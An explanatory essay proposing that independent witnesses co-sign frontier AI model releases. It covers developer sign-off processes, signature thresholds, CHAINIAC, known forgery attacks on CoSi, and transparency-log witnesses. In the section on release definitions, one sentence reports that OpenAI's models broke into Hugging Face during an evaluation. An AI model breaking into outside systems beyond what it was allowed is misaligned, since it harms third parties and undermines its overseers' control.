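# Threshold co-signing by independent witnesses as an approval design for frontier AI model releases

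## How a model release is approved today, and what a signature can prove

Under threshold co-signing, a digital release becomes valid only after a set number of separate parties have each added a cryptographic signature. In CHAINIAC, a 2017 design for software updates, the developers sign a new version, and independent servers then check it and add their own signatures. Regulators, auditors or other outside bodies could co-sign releases of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the same way. Today, the companies that build these models largely decide for themselves when to release them.

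### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current ability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term for models that are trained on a large data set, handle a wide range of tasks, and come near or surpass Google's other models in general ability. The core of such a model is a set of files holding its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. One training run produces many saved versions, which Google DeepMind treats as a single model as long as their basic capabilities come mainly from that run.

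Models usually reach people in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes research in isolated computing environments, followed by use by employees and then by outsiders. Google DeepMind also separates small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, from general release to the public. Most general releases are hosted services, in which the weights stay on machines the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. The developer can widen access in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

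The other route is to publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall them afterwards, and people who have them may be able to remove the safeguards. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists publishing the weights among the changes that can require a new safety review, even when the model is old.

For co-signing, a release is any step that makes a model available outside its developer, by either route. This definition excludes use by the developer's own staff, which carries some of the risk. A rule about releases does not cover evaluations, such as the one in the summer of 2026 during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

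### Who signs off inside the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three frameworks rely on developer sign-off, meaning the developer can approve a model's release without outside consent.

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches a "High" capability level in any of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A Safeguards Report then describes how the model could lead to severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, and how much risk remains. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee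 of OpenAI leaders, reviews the reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Only OpenAI's board has a stated power to overrule the decision, and it has a Safety and Security Committee to review such decisions. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, the committee can delay a release until it sees safety concerns resolved.

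These rules date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way, so the roles may change. Astra was still assessed under the existing framework. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. The phased rollout was under way two days later. OpenAI had written the threshold, measured the model against it, chosen the safeguards and approved the release. It may have done each of these things well, but its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree to any of them.

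Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2. The central document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which covers all the models then in public use. Individual releases don't each get a Risk Report, but a significantly more capable model gets its own analysis. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy.

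They share that decision afterwards with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can choose board members. Under the policy, a report needs approval from the board and the trust only when a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. The policy sets out no procedure for reversing ordinary approvals, though a board can generally overrule its chief executive.

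Since a revision in April, Anthropic's trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). An external review is required only when the report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The executives normally give their approval before these steps, so a critical review can appear after the decision it criticizes.

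Google DeepMind's framework gives less detail. If a model reaches one of its risk thresholds, external release must wait until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For the higher thresholds, that body also considers a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework doesn't name the person or committee responsible or describe a way to reverse an approval. However, in an update on its responsible-AI work, Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the governance section as thin and finds little external accountability in the framework as a whole.

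Developer sign-off can still end in a refusal. OpenAI pulled a new model's release in September 2026 amid security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These costly choices count against the idea that companies always approve their own products, but a company that pauses a release on its own authority can also resume it without outside approval.

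Outside scrutiny is growing too. Government review became an issue with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. This access lets evaluators find problems but does not by itself let them stop a release.

### Hashes, keys and thresholds

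Co-signing would let a machine check some of these approvals. It starts with a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of any size and produces a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but a tiny change to the input gives one that looks unrelated. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two people with copies of the same enormous weights file can therefore confirm that the copies match by comparing 64 characters.

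A signer also needs a pair of keys. The signer's software generates a very large random number, the private key, and computes a second number from it, the public key. This computation is easy but, with a sound scheme, impractical to reverse. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.

To sign a file *m*, the signer computes its hash H(*m*) and combines that hash with the private key to produce a signature *s*. To check *s*, anyone can compute H(*m*) from their own copy of the file and run a verification formula on the hash, the signature and the public key. The formula returns "valid" only if the holder of the matching private key signed that same hash. If someone has altered one bit of the file, the check fails.

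A threshold extends this to a group. In a *k*-of-*n* rule, *n* parties hold keys, and a release needs valid signatures from at least *k* of them. Suppose a published signing policy names five witnesses, A to E, and requires three. Any of the ten possible trios, such as A, C and E, can approve the release. Two signatures from A and one from C are not enough, because each witness counts only once. The policy can also require the developer's signature, so that the witnesses cannot release a model without the developer.

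The same numbers determine how many refusals stop a release. This blocking minority equals *n* − *k* + 1, which for 3-of-5 is also three, because three refusals leave only two witnesses to sign. If the threshold were raised to four, a thief would have to steal four keys instead of three, but two refusals or two lost keys would then halt a release. With a fixed number of signers, any gain in protection against false approval reduces protection against deadlock.

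Some arithmetic shows the attraction of a threshold. Suppose each key has a 5 percent chance of falling into an attacker's hands, independently of the others. With a single signer, the chance of a forged approval is 5 percent. With 3-of-5 it is the chance that the attacker gets at least three keys:

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 1 in 860, assuming the keys are compromised independently. If all five witnesses keep their keys on the same model of device, one flaw in it could expose every key, so the risk is at least as high as the chance of that flaw.

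Signatures also stop nothing unless something, such as a user's computer, a data center's software or a law, blocks releases that lack them.

### What a signer asserts

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a private key approved one exact file. It does not prove that the file is safe, or that the signer looked at it. The signing calculation needs only the file's hash, so a witness could sign a model after receiving 64 characters in an email.

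Signing one exact file also fits poorly with how developers approve models, because one assessment can cover several versions. Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already found to be below the High level. Each of those versions is a new file with a new hash, so the old signatures would not verify for it. Witnesses would have to sign every version or agree on a rule for which changes need new signatures.

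A signature on a single file also covers too little. OpenAI may rely on safeguards such as monitoring use and limiting who gets access, which are not part of the weights. To cover the safety of a hosted service, witnesses would need to co-sign a release manifest, a signed list that identifies the weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the safeguards and the test reports. Even then, users of a hosted service never receive the weights, so they cannot compute the hash. They need some other evidence that the model answering them is the one on the list.

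The meaning of a witness's signature matters as much as the document signed. At minimum, the witness confirms having seen a particular manifest, without giving an opinion of it. Software can do this in seconds, and having several witnesses publish what they saw makes it harder for a developer to test one version and quietly release another.

A witness can go further and assert "this meets a checkable rule", where a rule is checkable if competent people with the same evidence should reach the same answer. For example, a witness could check whether the hash of the model that evaluators tested matches the hash in the manifest. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level, and a witness could confirm that a model scored below them. That would not confirm that OpenAI had chosen the right thresholds or that the tests had revealed everything the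 model can do. OpenAI itself treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Anthropic already commissions a check of this limited kind, a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

"I judge this acceptable" is a much larger claim, and the developers' decisions depend on it. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Anthropic asks whether the benefits justify it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two careful reviewers could disagree about such a case without either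 making a mistake.

The effect of a 3-of-5 rule depends on what the witnesses sign. If two of the five report a different hash from the rest, there is a fault or a fraud somewhere, and it would be reckless to go ahead because the other three agree. If two of the five think the remaining risk is too high, the other three outvote them, and the threshold works as a vote among experts. The signed text therefore has to state exactly what each witness is asserting. Otherwise a reader may mistake a signature that only means "I saw this" for evidence of a safety review that nobody carried out.

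A developer could adopt much of this system on its own. Anthropic's security plans from October 2024 include multi-party authorization for access to model weights, and a company could similarly require several of its executives to sign each release. That would guard against a stolen key or a rogue employee, but the signers would still work for the same company, rely on the same evidence and share a commercial interest in the launch.

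## CHAINIAC: developer signatures first, then witness co-signatures

Anyone who controls the key that signs a software project's updates can install code on every computer that trusts the key. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias et al., 2017) divides this power between the project's developers and independent witness servers, with a separate threshold for each group. Users' computers reject any version that lacks the witnesses' co-signatures, which the witnesses produce with CoSi, an earlier signing protocol from several of the same researchers.

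### CoSi: many witnesses, one signature

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas et al., 2016) presents CoSi, which is designed for organizations whose signed statements many computers rely on, such as companies that vouch for websites' identities. A thief with such a company's key can sign a false statement and show it to only one victim, so nobody else finds out. Under CoSi, the company publishes a list of witnesses and sends each statement to them before anyone relies on it. The thief must then either steal many witnesses' keys as well or show the false statement to honest witnesses, who can publish it.

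CoSi uses Schnorr signatures, for which everyone agrees on a starting number *g* and a form of multiplication in which the powers of *g* repeat after *q* steps, where *q* is a prime number of about 256 bits. A signer picks a secret *x* smaller than *q* and publishes *X* = *g*ˣ. To sign a statement *S*, the signer picks a fresh random number *v* and computes three things:

*V* = *g*ᵛ

*c* = H(*V*, *S*)

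*r* = *v* − *cx* (mod *q*)

The signature is the pair (*c*, *r*). Anyone can check it by computing *g*ʳ*X*ᶜ and confirming that the hash of the result and *S* is *c*. The result equals *V* because *r* + *cx* = *v*. The random number *v* keeps *r* from revealing the secret *x*.

CoSi combines the work of many signers in four phases, with the organization that makes the statement acting as leader:

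1. Announcement: the leader tells the witnesses that a signing round has begun. It can include *S* at this point, which gives them time for slow checks.
2. Commitment: each witness *i* picks a random *v*ᵢ and sends back *V*ᵢ, which is *g* raised to the power *v*ᵢ. The leader multiplies these values together to get *V*.
3. Challenge: the leader computes *c* = H(*V*, *S*) and sends *c* to every witness, along with *S* if they don't have it yet.
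4. Response: each witness that agrees to sign returns *r*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ − *cx*ᵢ. The leader adds these values to get *r*.

The result (*c*, *r*) is a collective signature, one compact signature that proves many named parties signed the same statement. It has the same form as an individual signature, and the checker checks it with the same formula, using the product of all the witnesses' public keys in place of a single key.

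For a small example, let *g* = 2 and replace every product by its remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat after 11 steps, so *q* = 11. Three witnesses with the secrets 3, 5 and 9 have the public keys 8, 9 and 6, whose product reduces to 18. The witnesses pick the random numbers 6, 7 and 2 and send the commitments 18, 13 and 4, whose product reduces to 16. Suppose the hash of 16 and the statement is 5. The responses are then 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7. A checker computes 2⁷ × 18⁵, gets 16, and confirms that 16 and the statement hash to 5.

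Each witness must also prove that it knows the private key for its public key. Otherwise a dishonest witness could generate a key pair, divide its public key by an honest witness's public key, and publish the result. When the checker multiplied the two witnesses' published keys, the honest witness's key would cancel out, and the dishonest witness could sign for both.

CoSi can handle very large groups because the leader arranges the witnesses in a tree, and each one combines the values from those below it before passing them up. In tests with a simulated round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds, 8,192 witnesses produced a signature in slightly over two seconds on average. The signature is less than 100 bytes when nearly all of them are present. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A group that approves AI models would probably be far smaller than that,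 so it could attach each member's ordinary signature separately.

The leader can finish a round even if some witnesses are missing. In the basic version, the leader restarts the round without them and attaches a record of who was absent. The checker multiplies only the keys of the witnesses who took part. If the third witness in the example drops out, the group key changes from 18 to 3, the remainder of 8 × 9. The record shows which witnesses did not sign but not why, so a witness who refused on safety grounds looks the same as one whose server broke. A witness with an objection would have to publish it separately.

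Since the checker knows who signed, the rule for accepting a statement can depend on more than the number of signatures. Syta and colleagues suggest giving some witnesses more weight, or making the organization's own signature mandatory. They also describe a rule in which each region has its own threshold and a certain number of regions must meet theirs. A signing policy for AI models could require the developer, at least one government institute and three of five auditors, so that extra signatures from friendly auditors could not replace a missing institute's.

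The rule can depend on the situation. A phone maker might require co-signatures from half the witnesses for automatic updates but accept few or none when the owner unlocks the phone and installs an update by hand. This protects the maker from witnesses who withhold signatures to extort money. However, if an AI developer could use a similar exception alone, it could release a model that the witnesses had refused to sign.

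Witnesses in CoSi may do very little checking. Their main job is to make sure that a statement becomes public, although Syta and colleagues also recommend quick automatic checks. For slower checks, they propose two collective signatures, one to confirm that the witnesses saw the statement and another to confirm that they validated it. A witness that cannot finish checking in time can give only the first.

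### Attacks on CoSi and its replacements

Syta and colleagues published CoSi without a security proof. Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues then found practical attacks on CoSi and every similar scheme known at the time (*On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, 2019). In these schemes, participants exchange messages twice, first commitments and then responses. The schemes don't use pairings, a more specialized kind of elliptic-curve mathematics.

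The attacker plays the leader and opens many signing rounds with an honest witness at the same time. Say there are *m* rounds. The witness sends the commitments *V*₁ to *V*ₘ, and the attacker multiplies them to get *V*\*. The attacker also picks *S*\*, a statement that the witness would refuse to sign, and computes the challenge it would need, *c*\* = H(*V*\*, *S*\*). In each open round, the attacker can still influence the challenge by changing its own commitment or the harmless statement on offer. It searches for a combination in which

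*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₘ = *c*\* (mod *q*)

The witness then responds honestly in every round. Its responses add up to

(*v*₁ + … + *v*ₘ) − (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₘ)*x* = *v*\* − *c*\**x*

where *v*\* is the sum of the witness's random numbers. This is exactly the response that signs *S*\*. The witness agreed only to harmless statements, and the attacker now has its valid signature on a harmful one.

The search takes fewer steps when more rounds are open. In their conference slides, Drijvers and colleagues estimate 2⁶² steps with 15 parallel rounds and 2⁴⁵ with 127. In *On the (in)security of ROS*, Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues later described a much faster method that also works on CoSi when enough rounds are open. They used it to forge a related type of signature within seconds, with 256 simultaneous sessions. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) reduced the number of sessions to 192.

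Witnesses can avoid the attack by handling one round at a time. Model releases are rare, so this would be a small burden, but every witness's software would have to enforce it. Better schemes now exist, but they took several attempts to find. Drijvers and colleagues withdrew their first repair after finding a flaw in its proof, according to their paper *On the Provable Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2018). Their 2019 replacement, mBCJ, has a security proof and let 16,384 signers sign in about two seconds, but its signatures are more than twice as large as CoSi's.

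*MuSig2* (Nick, Ruffing and Seurin) solves the problem while keeping ordinary Schnorr signatures. Each signer sends at least two commitments, and a hash of everyone's commitments determines how they combine. If the attacker changes its own commitment, the honest signer's combined commitment changes too, so the attacker no longer has a fixed *c*\* to target.

FROST and BLS signatures are two other replacements. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies FROST, which lets any sufficiently large subset of the signers produce the group's signature. Syta and colleagues warn that threshold signatures often hide which members signed, which would be a drawback if the public needs to know which regulator approved a model. BLS signatures use pairings and need only one message from each signer. DEDIS,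 the research group that maintains CoSi's code, has switched to BLS and warns on its *Collective Signing* page against using the old package in other services. It also had to replace its first method of combining BLS signatures, which DEDIS warns in *package bls* that an attacker could exploit with a dishonestly chosen key.

CHAINIAC's prototype was built on CoSi, which anyone deploying the design today would need to replace. The rest of the design doesn't depend on CoSi. A small group of witnesses could avoid the attacks on CoSi and similar schemes by signing separately.

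### One release from start to finish

Suppose a project has five developers and requires three of them to approve each release. Its policy file lists all five developers' public keys and the threshold of three. Users receive the file when they first install the software, and Nikitin and colleagues assume that this first copy is genuine.

A new release contains source code, which people can read, and one or more binaries, the programs that computers run. The developers arrange the hashes of these files in a Merkle tree. They hash the hashes together in pairs and repeat until one remains, called the root. A change to any file changes the root. Someone who downloads a single file can check that it belongs to the release using a few neighboring hashes from the tree, three for a release of eight files.

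Each developer reviews the source code and signs the root with a personal key. The signed material also includes the root of the previous release, which fixes the new release's place in the project's history. When at least three developers have signed, they send everything to the witnesses.

Each witness checks the developers' signatures against the policy file. It also confirms that the previous release named in the proposal is the latest one in the public log, and that no other release already occupies the same place. Some witnesses also act as build verifiers, recompiling the source code and checking that it produces the released binaries.

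This last check matters because a developer could review clean source code and still sign a binary that an attacker has tampered with. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, since details such as the time can affect the result. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so anyone can compile the code and compare hashes. But few users will do so when building a program like the Tor Browser took 32 hours on a laptop of the time. CHAINIAC's verified builds give users evidence that several independent machines have already done this check. A company can also keep its source code private by showing it only to build verifiers who sign non-disclosure agreements. An AI release would need a different check, because retraining a frontier model to compare the files would be too expensive.

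If the checks succeed, the witnesses sign in two CoSi rounds, first to agree on the proposal and then to commit to it. The release then enters a public log. A user's computer can download the files from any server, even an untrustworthy one, because it verifies the collective signature and the files' place in the Merkle tree before installing them. Enforcement therefore happens on the user's computer, which rejects any release without the required signatures.

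The log also protects against coercion. A government could force three of the five developers to sign a version with a secret backdoor meant for one target. No computer would accept that version until the witnesses had co-signed it and it had entered the log, where others could find it. Public logs now use witnesses for a similar purpose.

Users' computers check only the witnesses' collective signature and rely on the witnesses to check the developers' signatures. Enough corrupted witnesses could therefore approve something no developer had signed. A policy requiring the developer's own signature, as CoSi allows, would prevent this.

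### Old computers and new keys

A computer that has been switched off for two years may not have the current witnesses' keys. CHAINIAC handles this with skipchains, logs whose entries link in both directions. A backward link is the hash of an earlier entry. A forward link is a signature on a later entry by the witnesses who were in charge at the earlier one. It cannot be a hash because the later entry does not exist when the earlier one is written. Some links skip many entries, so the number of links the computer must check to get from its last trusted entry to the newest one grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them.

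CHAINIAC divides the work among four roles so that the most powerful keys are also the least exposed:

| Role | What it does | Keys and timing |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | Appoints the witness group and can replace it | Offline keys, possibly divided among several developers; changes about once a year |
| CONFIG | Records the witnesses' current keys | Online keys; changes when witnesses or their keys change |
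| RELEASE | Lists the approved releases | The witnesses approve each entry with their CONFIG keys |
| TIME | Confirms which release is the latest | A new entry with each release, and otherwise every hour |

The TIME role guards against an attacker who blocks updates to keep a computer on an old version with known flaws. Before signing a TIME entry, witnesses check that its timestamp is close to the time on their own clocks, for example within five minutes. A computer that stops receiving fresh entries can detect that something is wrong.

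If attackers use stolen keys to take over the witness group, the developers can use the ROOT keys to appoint a new one. But Nikitin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls a computer's internet connection can block notice of the change, so the computer will continue to trust the stolen keys.

### Seven to approve, four to refuse

Nikitin and colleagues assume that up to *f* of the *n* witnesses may be faulty or corrupted. Their threat model requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 and sets the threshold at *k* = *n* − *f*. With ten witnesses, *f* can be as high as three, which gives a threshold of seven. (The formula *k* ≥ 2*n* + 1 in their security analysis is a misprint, since it would require more signatures than there are witnesses.)

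Requiring signatures from seven of the ten witnesses keeps the log's history consistent as long as at most three are corrupted. Any two groups of seven share at least four members (7 + 7 − 10 = 4), so at least one shared member is honest and will not sign two conflicting versions of the history. If the three corrupted witnesses do not respond, the other seven can still approve releases.

With four to six corrupted witnesses, a single history is no longer guaranteed. Four of them could sign one version with three honest witnesses and a conflicting version with the other three, creating a split view in which different people see different logs. Honest witnesses would still have checked each release in both versions. Seven corrupted witnesses can pass a bad release on their own if they include enough of the build verifiers.

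The blocking minority is 10 − 7 + 1 = 4. If four witnesses refuse to sign or their servers fail, only six signatures remain possible, and the release is blocked whether it is good or bad. Corrupting four witnesses is therefore enough to halt all releases, while approving a bad one takes seven.

If each witness has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least seven out of ten are compromised is about 1 in 12 million, and the chance that at least four are is about 1 in 970. CHAINIAC's thresholds favor safety over availability. This tradeoff suits AI releases if wrongly delaying a model does less harm than wrongly releasing one. It suits security updates less well, because a delay leaves users exposed to known flaws.

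The 3-of-5 rule used earlier would not meet CHAINIAC's requirement. A corrupted witness C could sign two conflicting histories, one with A and B and the other with D and E, and both would have enough signatures for approval. With five witnesses, CHAINIAC can tolerate only one corrupted member and needs four signatures. A group could still use 3-of-5 to vote on model releases if a separate system kept the public record consistent.

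### How the prototype performed

Nikitin and colleagues tested verified builds on 127 packages from Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. They rebuilt 27 packages that Debian requires, 50 of the most popular and 50 chosen at random, and compared each result with the hash Debian had published. Twenty packages did not match: eight required, two popular and ten random.

The popular and random packages came from a set that Debian listed as reproducible. The results give no sign that anyone tampered with the mismatched packages, but build verifiers following the rules would have refused to sign them. The failure rate was highest, at 30 percent, among the required packages, which tend to be the most important for security. Even a check with a clear right answer can produce many false alarms, and someone has to decide what to do about them.

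CHAINIAC needed little computing power. Adding a release took each witness 5 to 30 minutes of processor time per package, almost all of it spent on building. The researchers estimated that a server rented for $10 a month could keep up with Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day. Signing a snapshot of a full 52,000-package repository took about 20 seconds of processor time. Users needed 16 percent more data to check for updates than with Debian's usual tool.

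The researchers also replayed a month of activity from PyPI, a Python software repository, that included 1.5 million update requests from 400,000 users. Skipchains gave users security comparable to checking every update themselves and used a fifth of the bandwidth.

These tests provide little evidence of how a real group of witnesses would behave. The researchers measured build times on four simulated machines and extrapolated to larger groups, because the prototype could not yet handle failed builds gracefully. They ran up to 128 simulated witnesses on one server. No outside organization had to keep a witness running, investigate a mismatch or defend a refusal.

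### Who the witnesses answer to

In CHAINIAC, the developers choose the witnesses. Nikitin and colleagues advise them to pick trustworthy, independent parties in different places, but nothing in the design enforces this. The developers may also hold the ROOT keys, which let them replace the whole witness group. They are supposed to do this only after a theft or misconduct, but they could also replace witnesses who had refused to sign a release. The public log would record the change but not prevent it.

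This arrangement makes sense for a software project, where the witnesses protect honest developers from thieves and from governments that want secret backdoors. Outside witnesses for AI models would instead have to be able to stop a developer that sincerely wants to go ahead. The developer therefore could not have the power to appoint and dismiss them, and someone else would have to hold the equivalent of the ROOT keys.

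CHAINIAC's witnesses also check only whether a release conforms to the rules: the right people signed it, the binaries match the source code, and the history is consistent. The developers judge the quality of the software, and Nikitin and colleagues leave the details of that review outside their design. They acknowledge that honest, competent developers can miss "sophisticated backdoors masquerading as bugs". If that happened, every signature would be valid, the builds would match, and users would install the backdoor. The log would preserve evidence for a later investigation, and the TIME role would help users move to a corrected version.

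Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, found it unclear who would run the witnesses for Linux distributions such as Debian, and thought volunteers might be unwilling to store every version of every package. In their test, two years of Debian source packages took up 396 gigabytes. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that developers across a large distribution could spread the work by sharing one group of witnesses, but they don't identify organizations willing to join. Finding a few witnesses may be easier for AI models, because governments and auditors already have reasons to examine the models, but the work would require far more skill than running a server.

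Hof and Carle proposed checking software after its release. Debian would submit its releases and source code to a public log, and independent monitors would rebuild the packages and raise an alarm if something was wrong. Releases would not have to wait for slow builds, and the system would tolerate the irregularities of real projects, which turned out to be common. When Hof and Carle replayed 3,010 Debian updates, only 1,717 were free of unexpected changes that lacked a new version number. If witnesses had rejected updates with such changes before release, they would have blocked more than 40 percent of them.

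The disadvantage is that users may install a bad package before anyone notices. For software, a quick correction can limit the damage. A hosted AI model can similarly be withdrawn, but published weights cannot, so checking them after release would be too late.

Hof and Carle also argue that CHAINIAC provides weaker evidence for investigators than their own log, which guarantees access to the source code of every release and identifies who was responsible for each change. CHAINIAC offers part of this, since each developer signs with a personal key and Nikitin and colleagues say that the source code of a compromised release remains available for public scrutiny. However, the hashes in CHAINIAC's log can only prove that a copy of the code is genuine, so someone must still keep a copy. When a company shows its code only to build verifiers under non-disclosure agreements, the public cannot inspect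 it. The public could not inspect most frontier models either, because their developers keep the weights secret, so the witnesses would need a duty to preserve the evidence they had examined.

Even a complete log helps only if someone reads it. Hof and Carle describe an attack in which a developer and the distributor publish a malicious version 1.2.1, deliver it to one victim, and immediately release a clean version 1.3.0 to everyone else. Both versions follow the signing procedure and appear in the log, but hardly anyone has a reason to look at the malicious one. They propose publishing updates on a fixed schedule, or raising an alarm when two updates follow each other unusually quickly.

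## Systems in use: public log witnesses and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Several organizations now run witnesses for public logs, mostly as test services. These witnesses are outsiders who can withhold a signature, but they use almost no judgment in deciding whether to sign. Apple's devices refuse to send certain AI requests to any server whose software does not appear in a public log, but Apple alone approves that software.

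### How a witness checks a log

The operator of a transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs a checkpoint, a short statement of the number of entries and the tree's root hash. Before relying on an entry, a user's program, called a client, receives a checkpoint and the few hashes that prove the entry belongs to that tree.

This proof does not rule out a split view. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes how an operator could prove to a client that an entry is in one version of the log while showing another version to the monitors, who check the log for bad entries. Each version is internally consistent, so neither the client nor the monitors can find the fraud in their own copy.

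Witnesses make this harder because they keep a record of what they have signed. C2SP, a community project for cryptographic specifications, sets out the exchange in its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*:

1. The log adds entries and signs a new checkpoint.
2. It sends the checkpoint to each witness, along with the size of the log when that witness last signed and a consistency proof, a list of hashes showing that the old entries are all still in place.
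3. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the stated old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record.
4. The witness uses the proof to check that the new tree extends the one it signed before. If the log has not grown, the two root hashes must be identical.
5. The witness stores the new checkpoint and returns a co-signature that includes the current time.
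6. The log attaches the co-signatures to the checkpoint. A client accepts it only with enough signatures from witnesses the client trusts, and can check them offline.

Suppose a log grows from four entries to eight. The witness has stored the old root, *R*₄. The log sends the new root, *R*₈, and a hash, *X*, that covers the four new entries. The witness checks that H(*R*₄, *X*) equals *R*₈. If the operator had changed one of the first four entries, the new tree would contain a different hash in place of *R*₄, and the operator could not find an *X* that made the two values equal.

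A proof's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of log entries, and the protocol allows at most 63 hashes per proof. The witness does not need access to the entries, and it keeps only the latest checkpoint for each log.

The witness must check and store each checkpoint as a single operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrived together, it could approve both, store the larger checkpoint and then overwrite it with the smaller one. It would lose its record of the newest entries, and the log could replace them.

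### Choosing how many witnesses to require

Valsorda built a directory where people can look up each other's encryption keys. Its client requires co-signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, Valsorda's own software-maintenance organization. Waiting for the witnesses adds less than a second when someone registers a key.

A low threshold for clients means that monitors need more signatures. Valsorda gives the example of a client that accepts any three of ten witnesses. The other seven may have signed a different version of the log, so seven signatures would not assure a monitor that it had the client's version. With eight, at least one witness must have signed both versions (3 + 8 − 10 = 1), and an honest witness would not do that if they conflicted. The monitor therefore needs *n* − *k* + 1 signatures, the same number as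 the blocking minority.

The overlap helps only if the shared witness is honest. In the two-of-three directory, Geomys runs both the log and one of the witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could send one version of the log to Mullvad and another to TrustFabric, and co-sign both. Each version would have the two required signatures, so clients and monitors would accept either one. Requiring both outside witnesses would prevent this. The directory is a demonstration, but an AI developer would create the same weakness by counting a subsidiary or close partner among its witnesses.

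Valsorda's policy format can also count organizations instead of machines. An operator may run several witness servers for reliability, and any of them can sign, but the operator counts only once toward the threshold.

### What the co-signature leaves to monitors

Log witnesses check much less than CHAINIAC's witnesses, which also check the developers' signatures and the builds. A log witness confirms only that the log has grown without losing or changing old entries. Co-signatures from enough witnesses assure clients that everyone sees the same log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices. A witness for that log could not tell whether an entry was legitimate firmware.

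Möller, a developer of the signature log Sigsum, made a similar point on the project's mailing list. For someone deciding whether to accept an update, a co-signature is evidence that the log has published the item in a way that is hard to undo. Anyone who finds a bad entry can prove that it was there, but someone has to look for it first. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* states, "Lies can also be recorded in logs."

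Monitors do that work, and they have to download every entry because an ordinary log provides no proof that a search has returned all the relevant ones. Who can recognize a bad entry depends on what the log contains. Google's log for the Go programming language records a hash for each version of each software package, so anyone can check that no version has two different hashes. In a log of website certificates, only a site's owner can tell whether a certificate for that site is genuine.

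Anyone could check some of the claims in a log of AI releases, but not all of them. Anyone could notice if a developer had logged two different hashes under one model name and version, and anyone who downloaded published weights could compare their hash with the entry. But if the weights were secret, only people with access to them could check that the hash belonged to the model that evaluators had tested. Nobody could tell from the log whether the tests were any good.

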